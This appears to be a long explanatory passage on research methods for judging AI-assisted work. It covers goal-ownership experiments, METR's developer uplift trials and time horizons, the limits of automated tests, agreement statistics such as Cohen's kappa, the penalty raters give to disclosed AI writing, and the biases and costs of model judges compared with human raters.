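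Feelings can also affect what people do next, in which case a quality rating can favor the wrong option. For example, in *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 American adults either to write their own personal goals or to retype goals that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections on the past year. The retyping kept physical effort similar between the groups.

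A model judge scored the goals on whether they were specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound, a common checklist for good goals. It gave the AI's goals 4.69 out of 5 and the participants' own goals 3.70. Human raters, who checked a sample of 90, also clearly preferred the AI's goals, but the participants' self-ratings favored their own.

| Measure | Own goals | AI's goals |
|---|---|---|
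| Quality according to the model judge (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Felt ownership (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Importance (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Acted on at least two goals within two weeks | 72.8% | 46.6% |

The self-ratings, unlike the quality scores, were higher for the goals that people later acted on. People also remembered their own goals better, even though the AI's goals contained more numbers and deadlines. The maker's premium was useful here because the person who felt it also had to do the work. Feeling attached to your own cover letter has no such advantage, because the employer who reads it doesn't share the feeling.

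Chi and colleagues' results call for some caution because the study relied on people's own reports of whether they had taken "at least one concrete action" toward each goal, and only 71% of participants answered the follow-up. People may also have chosen goals they were already working toward, which would raise both their sense of ownership and their chance of acting. The estimate that ownership accounts for about a third of the difference in action is imprecise, with an interval that only just excludes zero. Chi and colleagues argue that the direction of cause is clear because they measured ownership first. This order shows that acting didn't cause the ownership, but it doesn't show that ownership caused the action, because the experiment did not vary ownership separately from who wrote the goals. Retyping a finished goal is also an extreme way of using AI, and people who edited the AI's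 suggestions might have felt more committed.

The loss of ownership was also about 55% larger among people who generally doubted their own abilities than among those who were confident in them. An average rating from a mixed group would hide this difference, and people who doubt their abilities may be the most likely to ask an AI for help with their goals.

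## Objective measures and what they miss

Because people may inflate their ratings of one option more than another, many researchers prefer measures that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Such measures remove several biases, but researchers still have to decide which tasks to measure and what counts as finishing them, and those choices can also bias a comparison.

### What each measure records

Time on task is how long a person takes to finish a job. Software can record it in a laboratory, but in field studies people usually log their own hours, as the developers did in METR's early-2025 trial. Timing keeps researchers from mistaking ease for speed. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, small jobs felt clearly easier with a chatbot but took almost as long as without one. Timing doesn't fully remove the effect of participants' wish to please, because they know when they are using AI and may work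 harder in the condition they hope will do better.

Counting correct answers requires an answer key, but it keeps out of the score both overconfidence, like that of the people who answered LSAT questions with ChatGPT, and attachment to an answer that took ten minutes to work out. The score measures the person and the AI together, though, so a good score doesn't show that the person added anything.

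Programmers can check code in a similar way with automated tests, which run a program on prepared inputs and compare its output with the expected output. The result is the same whoever wrote the code, so neither the writer's pride nor an outsider's prejudice against AI work can affect it. But the tests cover only the behavior that somebody thought to test.

To find out what people have learned, researchers take the AI away and give them a new test, ideally days or weeks later. This keeps the false sense of skill that can come from working with a good assistant out of the results. But the scoring can still mislead. KnowSim's learning score is the share of the available improvement that a person achieved, so it depends heavily on where the person started. On a 10-point test, a beginner who goes from 2 to 3 scores 1/8, while an expert who drops from 9 to 8 through one careless mistake scores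 −1, which cancels out the progress of eight such beginners.

Behavior logs record what people do, such as the suggestions they accept and the words they type, so they avoid errors from faulty memory or embarrassment about admitting to AI use. But in logs like those of Zhang and colleagues, a writer who rejects a suggestion and then types the same idea in her own words appears to have thought of it herself.

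### METR's second trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 to find out how much newer tools were helping developers. As in the first trial, METR randomly decided whether developers could use AI for each task they submitted, and the developers recorded their own times. In February, METR (2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. The last column of the table applies each result to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

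| Group | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Time for a 100-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial (16 developers) | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer | 119 minutes |
| Second trial, returning developers (10) | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 82 minutes |
| Second trial, new developers (47) | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 96 minutes |

METR reports the second trial's results as speedups of −18% and −4%. The minus signs mean that tasks took less time with AI. Both confidence intervals include zero, so chance alone could explain the time savings.

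METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had kept some tasks out of it so they wouldn't risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

Random assignment balances only the tasks that developers submit, so it can't correct for the ones they withhold. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. With AI, six would take 95 minutes and four would take 20, so AI would cut the average from 100 minutes to 65. If she withholds the four tasks that suit AI best, the trial will show a saving of 5% instead of 35%.

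This argument assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up. In the first trial they badly misjudged AI's average effect, but someone who is too optimistic about every task may still be right that AI will help more with one than another. If they couldn't tell, the tasks they withheld would resemble the ones they submitted, and withholding them would hardly affect the result. METR also points out that only a minority of developers and tasks were missing, which limits the bias, although the missing developers probably include some of the heaviest users of AI.

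METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged people from taking part. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people mainly gave up on long tasks, the recorded times without AI would be too short, and AI would again look less helpful than it was. METR concluded that the trial was only very weak evidence of how much the tools had improved.

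Running several AI agents at once also makes time records hard to interpret. Suppose a developer has three tasks that would each take an hour by hand. With AI, each needs 10 minutes of instructions, after which an agent works alone for 50 minutes. If she gives the three sets of instructions back to back, she finishes everything in 80 minutes instead of 180, which is 2.25 times as fast. But if she records each task from start to finish, she will write down 60 minutes for each, and AI will seem to have saved no time. If she records only the time she spent giving instructions, she will write down 10 minutes for each, and AI will seem to have made her six times as fast.

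Some of the developers METR studied said they worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. Measuring how much someone finishes in a whole day would avoid counting the overlapping time twice, but the researcher would then have to compare days spent on different work.

### Code that passes its tests

Faster work may also be worse. Some developers in METR's second trial said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation they did, differed depending on whether they could use AI, but the time records don't reflect these differences.

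METR (2025) earlier examined how much automated tests can miss. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the projects in the first trial and passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. The researchers then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and found that no project could have accepted any of them without changes. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most lacked proper documentation. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix an attempt that passed, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for the whole task. A study that measured time only until the tests passed would leave out those 26 minutes.

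These were rough judgments about a few attempts, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the code. In a larger study, METR (2026) asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. Most of the patches had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every approval rate by 68%, so an AI whose patches they approved 34% of the time would score 50%.

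Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 points lower with maintainers than on the benchmark. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the gap is out of date. The agents also had only one attempt, while a human developer can revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. METR thought better instructions might fix many of the problems.

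The tests mostly erred in the AI's favor. When the maintainers reviewed some patches that had failed, they found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of 27 issues. The size of the error also varied between models (a differential bias). GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models, so test scores alone would have overstated GPT-5's performance relative to theirs.

### Tasks that people do because AI makes them cheap

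Even if every task is done well, time saved depends on which tasks a study counts, as in the example of the researcher and her dashboards. A note by METR (2026) gives a general rule. It calls the gain from AI "uplift," the tasks people did before they had AI "old tasks," and the tasks they choose once they have it "new tasks." Under simplifying assumptions,

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

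In METR's example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four code changes, which take an hour each. AI then halves the time for a code change. Her old list of tasks now takes six hours, so her uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or +33%. In a full eight-hour day, she now writes four documents and eight code changes. These would have taken 12 hours before, so her uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or +50%.

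The increase in value depends on how useful the extra code is. METR assumes that value is the square root of the number of documents multiplied by the number of code changes, so a lot of code with little documentation is worth less than a balanced mix. The value of her day rises from √16 = 4 to √32 ≈ 5.7, or +41%. The bounds move further apart as AI gets better at one kind of work. If a code change used to take five hours and now takes one, the three figures become +67%, +124% and +200%.

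An experiment that uses a fixed list of old tasks will therefore tend to understate the value of AI, while a log of what people now do with AI will tend to overstate it. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that someone does only because AI made it easy, like the dashboards.

The inequality holds only if people know how much AI helps them with each task. Someone who wrongly believes that AI is good at a certain job may spend more time on it and get less done. So the overconfidence that distorts self-ratings can also change what people do, and a time record will include the wasted hours without showing their cause.

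Conversation logs also make it hard to measure how much time AI saves. METR illustrates this with an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory (2025) that Claude raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for a task by about 80%. But the 80% came from a language model's guesses about how long the work in each conversation would have taken without Claude. People are also more likely to ask Claude for the jobs it does best. It might write a memo from supplied notes five times as fast as a person, but we can infer little from that about how much time it would save on the memos people still write themselves. METR thinks the 17% estimate is probably too high.

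### Work with no answer key

Tests and answer keys also limit researchers to work that a computer can check. METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI has a predicted 50% chance of completing. METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve relating those times to an AI's success rate. To score thousands of attempts, it uses self-contained tasks with clear criteria, which it considers much "cleaner" than real work.

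Estimates of how long tasks take people are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have needed longest are the most likely to give up. Including the failures raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

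Longer tasks are not always harder for an AI. Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Increasing an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

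Models have also become too capable for these tasks to measure well. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original time horizons took people eight hours or less, and by May METR was warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. On a more open-ended research task, the model chose poorly which measures of success to focus on, a weakness that tests of checkable work alone would have missed.

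METR added longer tasks and some open-ended ones in November. Its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers abilities that could speed up AI research, which the full title describes as "getting harder to measure." The time horizon on checkable tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

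The models may still be getting better at judgment. METR rated the evaluations designed by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar," up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Counting only usable evaluations would have hidden this improvement, but grading the unusable ones requires relying on people's opinions again.

Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR acknowledges that the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates and that there are too few judgment tasks to predict how fast models will improve at them. These problems will probably get worse, because timing people on a task that takes weeks is slow and expensive, and someone has to read every attempt when answers can't be checked automatically.

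AI has improved fastest at work that is easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where companies can easily verify answers and so train models on them. Scores on such tasks may overstate how good AI is at other work. In November, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks its employees gave them than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set, though people disagree about what that gap means.

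### Better experiments and their costs

METR has proposed several ways to avoid the problems of its second trial, including shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. These should persuade more people to agree to work without AI. But returning to $150 an hour would triple the wage bill, and a trial lasting a few days is too short to measure how people reorganize their work over several months.

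Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back the ones that suit AI best. But developers would no longer be doing work they had chosen and knew well, which is what made METR's trials realistic. Fixed tasks also require many engineers. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests having two or three software engineers do each task for a better estimate, and never giving an engineer the same task twice, because the second attempt would be much faster. Many engineers would still refuse to work without AI, so the post suggests reusing old recorded times, as long as the tasks are not in the models' training data.

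Researchers could instead randomly assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part because they could lose AI altogether. The results would also be less precise, because differences between developers would no longer cancel out. If developers' average task times typically differed by 50%, splitting 57 developers into two groups would give a margin of error of about 26 percentage points, larger than the 18% time saving METR estimated for its returning developers.

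METR's other proposals don't require anyone to give up AI. It could study work records, but these have no comparison group. For example, METR cites a figure that Claude Code writes about 4% of the code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but this doesn't show how long people would have taken to write them. Better questionnaires combined with time-use studies would be cheap, but they would bring back the biases of self-ratings. METR also continues to test AI agents on their own, which avoids recruiting developers for each new model but doesn't measure how much people get done with the agents' help.

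## External raters, blind judging and model judges

Much of the work people do with AI has no answer key, so researchers who don't want to rely on users' ratings of their own work need external raters. These raters have no effort of their own to justify, but they often disagree with one another and have biases that the users don't. The value of their scores depends on who they are, what they know about the work, and how many of them rate each item.

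### Running a rating study

Hemmatian, Keshmirian and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Player Alternate Uses Test*, tested whether people think of more original ideas with a human partner or with GPT-4. They asked 62 students to find unusual uses for a book, a fork and a tin can. Each student had one four-minute chat with another person and one with GPT-4, and spent a third session reading a fixed list of ideas. The study produced 1,928 ideas, and the researchers needed an originality score for each.

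Hemmatian and colleagues hired about 225 online workers as raters. Crowd workers were suitable because the researchers defined an original idea as one that other people would be unlikely to think of, which ordinary people can judge fairly well. For example, using a brick as a doorstop is common, while using it as a "passive thermal battery" is original. Judging whether the battery would work takes an expert, just as Maier and colleagues needed raters from the car industry to judge ideas for car parts.

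Researchers can also ask the people who would use the work to judge it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six models some of its own work tasks, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Another organization might accept less, but Epoch's standard is the right one for deciding whether Epoch should use the models.

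Raters should not know who or what produced each item. They should also see items from all conditions in random order, so that they judge every item against the same mix. Hiding the source is easier when the items look alike. Hemmatian and colleagues told students whether their partner was a human or GPT-4, because GPT-4's delays and wordiness had made it hard to disguise as a human in early tests. They also limited GPT-4 to one idea per turn, in a single sentence with no introduction. This kept the chats comparable, and it should make GPT-4's ideas harder for a rater to recognize.

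A rating scale works best when each question covers one quality. Hemmatian and colleagues used a five-point scale for originality and treated usefulness separately. If they had asked only how good each idea was, raters who cared about practicality would have judged a different quality from raters who cared about surprise.

No rater could have scored all 1,928 ideas carefully, so Hemmatian and colleagues collected about six ratings per idea, with each person rating roughly 50 ideas. When different people rate different ideas, an idea can get a low score just because it went to strict raters. The researchers therefore used a statistical model that estimates each rater's strictness and adjusts for it. Strictness varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.54 points on a five-point scale.

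They also compared the crowd's ratings with those of two researchers who had already rated the ideas on some of the fixed lists. The crowd's average ratings correlated with the researchers' at 0.54, which is modest because these lists contained ideas that both researchers agreed were either very original or very unoriginal, and those should be the easiest to tell apart. The crowd did rank the lists in the expected order, with the uncreative human ideas lowest, GPT-4's ideas in the middle and the creative human ideas highest. On the main question, the crowd rated ideas from chats with GPT-4 lower than ideas from chats with people by 0.11 points, a difference well within chance.

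### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two raters give the same answer, but raters can agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement.

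*EmbodiSafety* (2026), which tests how well AI systems that act in the physical world recognize and respond to risks, used kappa to compare model judges with people. Two experts independently marked 400 responses as passing or failing, then settled their disagreements to produce the final labels. The researchers measured the experts' agreement from their initial judgments, because settling the disagreements had removed them from the final labels.

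In the larger of the benchmark's two sets, 144 of 300 responses passed, or 48%. Two raters who each passed 48% of responses at random would agree on 0.48² + 0.52² = 50% of them. If they actually agreed on 90%, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.8. If 95% of responses passed instead, the raters would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% by chance, so 97% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.68. When nearly all the items deserve the same label, raters can therefore agree on a high percentage of them mostly by chance.

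Low agreement doesn't make ratings useless. In Morabito and colleagues' study, two people's scores for the same piece of work correlated at only about 0.30. If their disagreements are random, a standard formula predicts how closely the average of *k* raters would match the average of another *k* raters:

reliability = *k* × 0.30 / (1 + (*k* − 1) × 0.30)

The result is 0.56 with three raters, 0.72 with six, and 0.90 with 20. Six raters who often disagree can therefore produce a usable score for each item, though a single rater can't.

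### What averaging removes

The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent. Suppose instead that all raters take 0.3 points off any idea they think came from an AI. The table combines this invented penalty with the differences in strictness that Hemmatian and colleagues found. With *n* raters, the typical error from strictness is 0.54/√*n*, and the total error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors.

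| Raters per idea | Typical error from strictness | Shared penalty | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 24 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Using six raters instead of one removes a lot of error, but using 100 instead of six costs almost 17 times as much and doesn't change the penalty. Real ratings are noisier than this because two equally strict people can still judge the same idea differently. Adding raters reduces this noise in the same way, but not the penalty.

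### The penalty for disclosed AI work

The penalty in the table is invented, but people do rate work lower when they know AI helped make it. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) is a study of essays and stories by 407 people. Some wrote alone, some used ChatGPT to polish their drafts, and some had ChatGPT write the first draft and then directed the revisions. Another 786 people each rated six of these texts. The researchers told only about half of the raters how AI had been involved.

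Raters who knew that ChatGPT had written the first draft gave the text a significantly lower score. Knowing that a person had written alone made no significant difference. Disclosure also left fewer AI-drafted essays among the top-ranked ones, but it did not have this effect on stories. It tended to make raters disagree more about the same text, and raters who were confident in their own writing lowered their scores more than others did. Revealing the source therefore adds both noise and a shared bias to a study's ratings, and averaging over more raters reduces only the noise.

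Li and colleagues used GPT-3.5, and people are now much more used to AI writing. But *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, found that the penalty persisted in a much larger series of experiments, run over about two years with 27,491 people. Participants read the same text with different information about its author, so differences in the writing can't explain the results. Disclosing AI's involvement lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, or about 0.3 points for a text that would otherwise score 5 out of 7.

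*People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes 16 experiments in which Raj and colleagues tried to eliminate this penalty. They varied the genre, emotional tone and narrator, and replaced the human characters with aliens and robots. They also had participants read articles about AI's capabilities, and gave the program a name and a gender. None of these changes reliably reduced the penalty. Perceived authenticity explained the lower ratings better than anything else they measured.

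Whether the penalty is a mistake depends on what people are asked to judge. A reader who values a poem as the expression of somebody's experience has a reason to value it less if nobody had the experience. But in an experiment with 3,590 people, Raj and colleagues asked some participants to judge the text on qualities such as coherence and logic, and the penalty was no smaller. The same words are equally coherent whoever wrote them, so those ratings were biased.

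Raters were also just as harsh when the researchers told them that a person had used AI as a tool, so the person's contribution to the co-created work did not raise its ratings. Carson and colleagues found that creators also tend to rate their AI-assisted work below their unaided work, but unlike outside raters, they know how much of it they did.

All of these experiments asked online participants to judge essays, stories or poems, and people may care less about who wrote a user manual or a piece of code. The penalty is also modest, so it could reverse a close comparison between AI-assisted and unaided writing, but not a difference of one or two points.

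### Raters who guess the source

Blind rating removes the label, but raters can still guess a text's source. Baumler and colleagues found that people's edited drafts stayed closer to the AI's style than to their own, so a reader who knows that style may recognize it even after a careful edit.

Suppose blinded raters take off 0.3 points whenever they suspect AI, and they suspect it in 70% of AI-assisted texts and 20% of unaided ones. The average penalty is then 0.21 points for AI-assisted texts and 0.06 for unaided ones, a bias of 0.15 points. With accurate labels, the bias would be 0.3 points. Blinding halves the bias here, and would remove it only if raters suspected both kinds of text equally often.

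Researchers can ask raters to guess the source of each text after they have scored it. If the guesses are no better than chance, suspicion can't have favored either condition. If they are better than chance, the blinding partly failed, but the guesses don't show how much that affected the scores. Comparing the scores of suspected and unsuspected texts doesn't show this either, since a rater may have suspected AI because she found the text dull. Asking for the guess before the score would make every rater think about AI while judging the text.

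Giving all the texts the same layout makes it harder for raters to guess where each one came from. Researchers can remove the headings and bullet points from a chatbot's answers before showing them to raters, but this can make a long answer worse, because headings help people find things.

### Model judges

A model judge can be far cheaper than human raters. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) had 208 people caption 20 images each, for a total of 4,160 captions. Three graduate students spent an average of 54 hours grading them, at a total cost of $6,480, or about $1.56 per caption. GPT-4o graded them for $11.67, less than a third of a cent per caption, plus a day of programming. A researcher can also keep using the same version of a model for years, so it won't grow stricter over time as Chatbot Arena's voters did.

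Model judges sometimes agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, as GPT-5 did in Morabito and colleagues' study. In Svikhnushina and Pu's study, GPT-4 matched participants' ratings better than human outsiders did. Errors that human raters make just as often are not a good reason to dismiss model judges.

Researchers sometimes check a model judge against other models instead of people, which is weaker evidence. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), three strong models each agreed with a fourth, gpt-4.1-mini, on more than 97% of 500 safety judgments. If most of the answers were clearly safe, much of that agreement would be due to chance. Models trained on similar text may also make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement wouldn't show that the judgments are correct.

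Model judges also don't always agree with each other. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used three smaller models to judge about 280,000 responses and took the majority verdict. Any two of the judges agreed on only about 36% to 53% of responses, and all three agreed on about 22%. Two judges guessing at random on a yes-or-no question would agree half the time. A majority vote produces a label even when the judges hardly agree, so researchers should report the agreement as well as the label.

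A model judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether models could tell sound research proposals from weak ones, as judged by experts. With an ordinary prompt, LLaMA-3.3-70B recognized all the sound proposals but only 5.4% of the weak ones. With a stricter prompt, it recognized 55.6% of the weak proposals but only 74.4% of the sound ones. Its average accuracy across the two kinds of proposal rose from 53% to 65%, which is still poor. LLaMA-3.3-70B is an old model, but the result is a reason to test a judge on items that deserve a low score as well as on good ones.

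A model asked to judge several qualities at once can fail to distinguish between them. When Almog and colleagues asked GPT-4o in a single request to grade captions on how interesting, effortful and accurate they were, it sometimes gave all three qualities the same grade and explanation, so they switched to a separate request for each quality.

A model judge might also favor writing that resembles its own, which would raise its scores for AI-assisted work relative to unaided work, and for work made with its own company's models relative to another's. The studies above provide too little evidence to estimate the size of this bias. In Morabito and colleagues' study, GPT-5's ratings correlated less with human ratings for work made with GPT models than for work made with Claude models. This doesn't show favoritism, because adding half a point to every text made with a GPT model would not have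 changed the correlation within that group.

To find out whether a model judge favors its own company's models, researchers need to compare average scores instead of correlations. Suppose people give two companies' models 3.5 each, and a judge made by the first company gives its own company's model 4.2 and the other 3.8. The judge scores both models higher than people do, by 0.7 and 0.3 points, and the extra 0.4 for its own company's model is the sign of favoritism. Using a judge from a third company reduces the risk, although models from different companies may share a style.

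Some language models mark down creative work even more than people do when a label says an AI made it, so researchers should hide the source from model judges as well. A model judge could reward the style of AI writing and still penalize work labeled as AI-made.

### Judging research proposals

Testing a model judge against experts works only if the experts agree. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) chose a task on which experts mostly disagree. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four of them scored each proposal from 1, comparable to a typical language model's output, to 5, comparable to a proposal from a full-time safety researcher. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

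Before the discussions, when a researcher preferred one of two proposals, researchers from the other pair agreed only 53% of the time, close to chance. Discussion alone didn't help, since overall agreement was 49% afterward, but agreement reached 68% for preferences that researchers reported holding with strong confidence. This improvement can't come simply from two people persuading each other, because Baig and colleagues compared each preference with the scores of people outside that discussion. But the 68% figure comes from only 65 comparisons, and agreement on strongly confident preferences was already 59% before the discussions.

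To test models, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. They estimated that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so they drew one researcher's score at random for each proposal and checked which was higher. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%, so the 77% estimate may be a little low.

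The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Other models scored as low as 41%, and almost all of their scores could have come from guessing. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test can't reliably rank the models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, so strength in other abilities does not seem to guarantee this kind of judgment.

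Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' estimated probability that one was better by up to 25 percentage points, a fault that would also matter in an ordinary rating study. Researchers can reduce this error by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the estimates. Baig and colleagues did this, but the models most affected by order still tended to score worse.

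Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Their explanations suggested that this drove their choice in 42% of cases when both proposals answered the same question, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as its overall 60%, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs with the same question, which is worse than guessing. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

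The comparison with people wasn't entirely even. The researchers could discuss the proposals and change their minds, while each model judged alone. The researchers had only 90 minutes for about 15 proposals and another hour for discussion, and a LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* doubted that either side had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The answer counted as correct was one confident researcher's preference, so a model that disagreed could have been right about which project would work. The test is still a reasonable measure of whether a model could stand in for an experienced researcher's quick opinion, and so far no model can.

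### People who know that a model will grade them

The choice of judge can also change the work itself. Almog and colleagues told 103 participants that a college graduate would grade their captions and the other 105 that ChatGPT would. Everyone could earn an extra dollar for each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its image.

| Measure | Human grader | ChatGPT as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a caption | 229 characters | 251 characters |
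| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Use of outside tools | about 10% | about 20% |

People who expected ChatGPT to grade them wrote longer captions in less time. Among captions of equal length, theirs were worse by 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations. Both the graduate students and GPT-4o graded the captions lower, so the drop wasn't just due to the model judge. The students' grades also show that it isn't safe to assume a machine will reward length and a person won't.

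This compares captions of equal length, so it doesn't show that the captions were worse overall. Expecting ChatGPT to grade their captions also made people write more, and a longer caption may earn a better grade. People who expected ChatGPT were also about twice as likely to use outside tools, measured mainly by whether they pasted in text. That can't explain the lower quality, since captions written with outside help tended to be better. Almog and colleagues ran the experiment in late 2024, and people may now be more used to having machines grade their work.

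In a study of co-creation, it is safest to tell all participants the same thing about who will judge their work. If people working alone expect an expert judge and people working with AI expect a model, a difference in quality could come from that expectation rather than from using AI. The experiment also suggests that a company may not get the same work as before if it replaces its human reviewers with a model to cut assessment costs.

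### Choosing between kinds of rater

The costs in the table come from different tasks, so they give only a rough idea of the scale.

| Rater | Cost | Main biases | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | About an hour of researchers' time per usable pair in Baig and colleagues' study | Personal views about which methods work, and possible recognition of AI text | Correctness, soundness, and risks that other people would miss |
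| Target users | Their working time, which is often scarce | They may know who made the output, or have helped to choose the tool | Whether an email, report or program does its job |
| Crowd workers | About 42 cents per text in Li and colleagues' study | The penalty for AI work, and trust in fluent mistakes | Clarity, enjoyment, and originality in everyday ideas |
| Model judges | Less than a third of a cent per caption in Almog and colleagues' study | Sensitivity to instructions and order, and perhaps a preference for their own style | Large numbers of outputs with clear criteria, after a check against people |

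Experts are easy to overrate. Baig and colleagues used about 90 hours of researchers' time to get 92 pairs with reasonably reliable labels, and their experts' preferences were close to random before filtering. Paying for expertise makes sense when an expert can determine the answer to a question, such as whether a contract clause is enforceable. When the question is mostly a matter of taste, six ordinary readers may be better value than one expert. If the question is whether a client will accept a proposal, the client's own verdict is better evidence than ratings from experts or ordinary readers.

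Researchers can use a model to rate many drafts cheaply, then correct its scores using blind human ratings of a random sample. Suppose a model scores 2,000 drafts, half written alone and half written with AI, and rates the AI-assisted ones 0.5 points higher on average. People then rate a random 100 drafts of each kind without knowing which is which. If the model's scores average 0.4 points above the human ratings for AI-assisted drafts and 0.1 above for drafts written alone, the model favors AI-assisted drafts by 0.3 points, and the best estimate of the real improvement is 0.2 points.

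That correction is uncertain. If the gap between the model's score and the human score typically varies by 1 point from draft to draft, the estimate of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.14, so the true bias could easily be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.6. Rating 400 drafts of each kind would halve the error. Researchers can sometimes avoid this work by using a published test of model judges. *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (Wiggers, 2026) announces one from the research institute Ai2, with data and code for checking how reliably a model judges novelty and a pipeline for building new tests. A judge that does well on such a test could still be biased toward one condition in a particular study, and only human ratings from both conditions can show whether it is.
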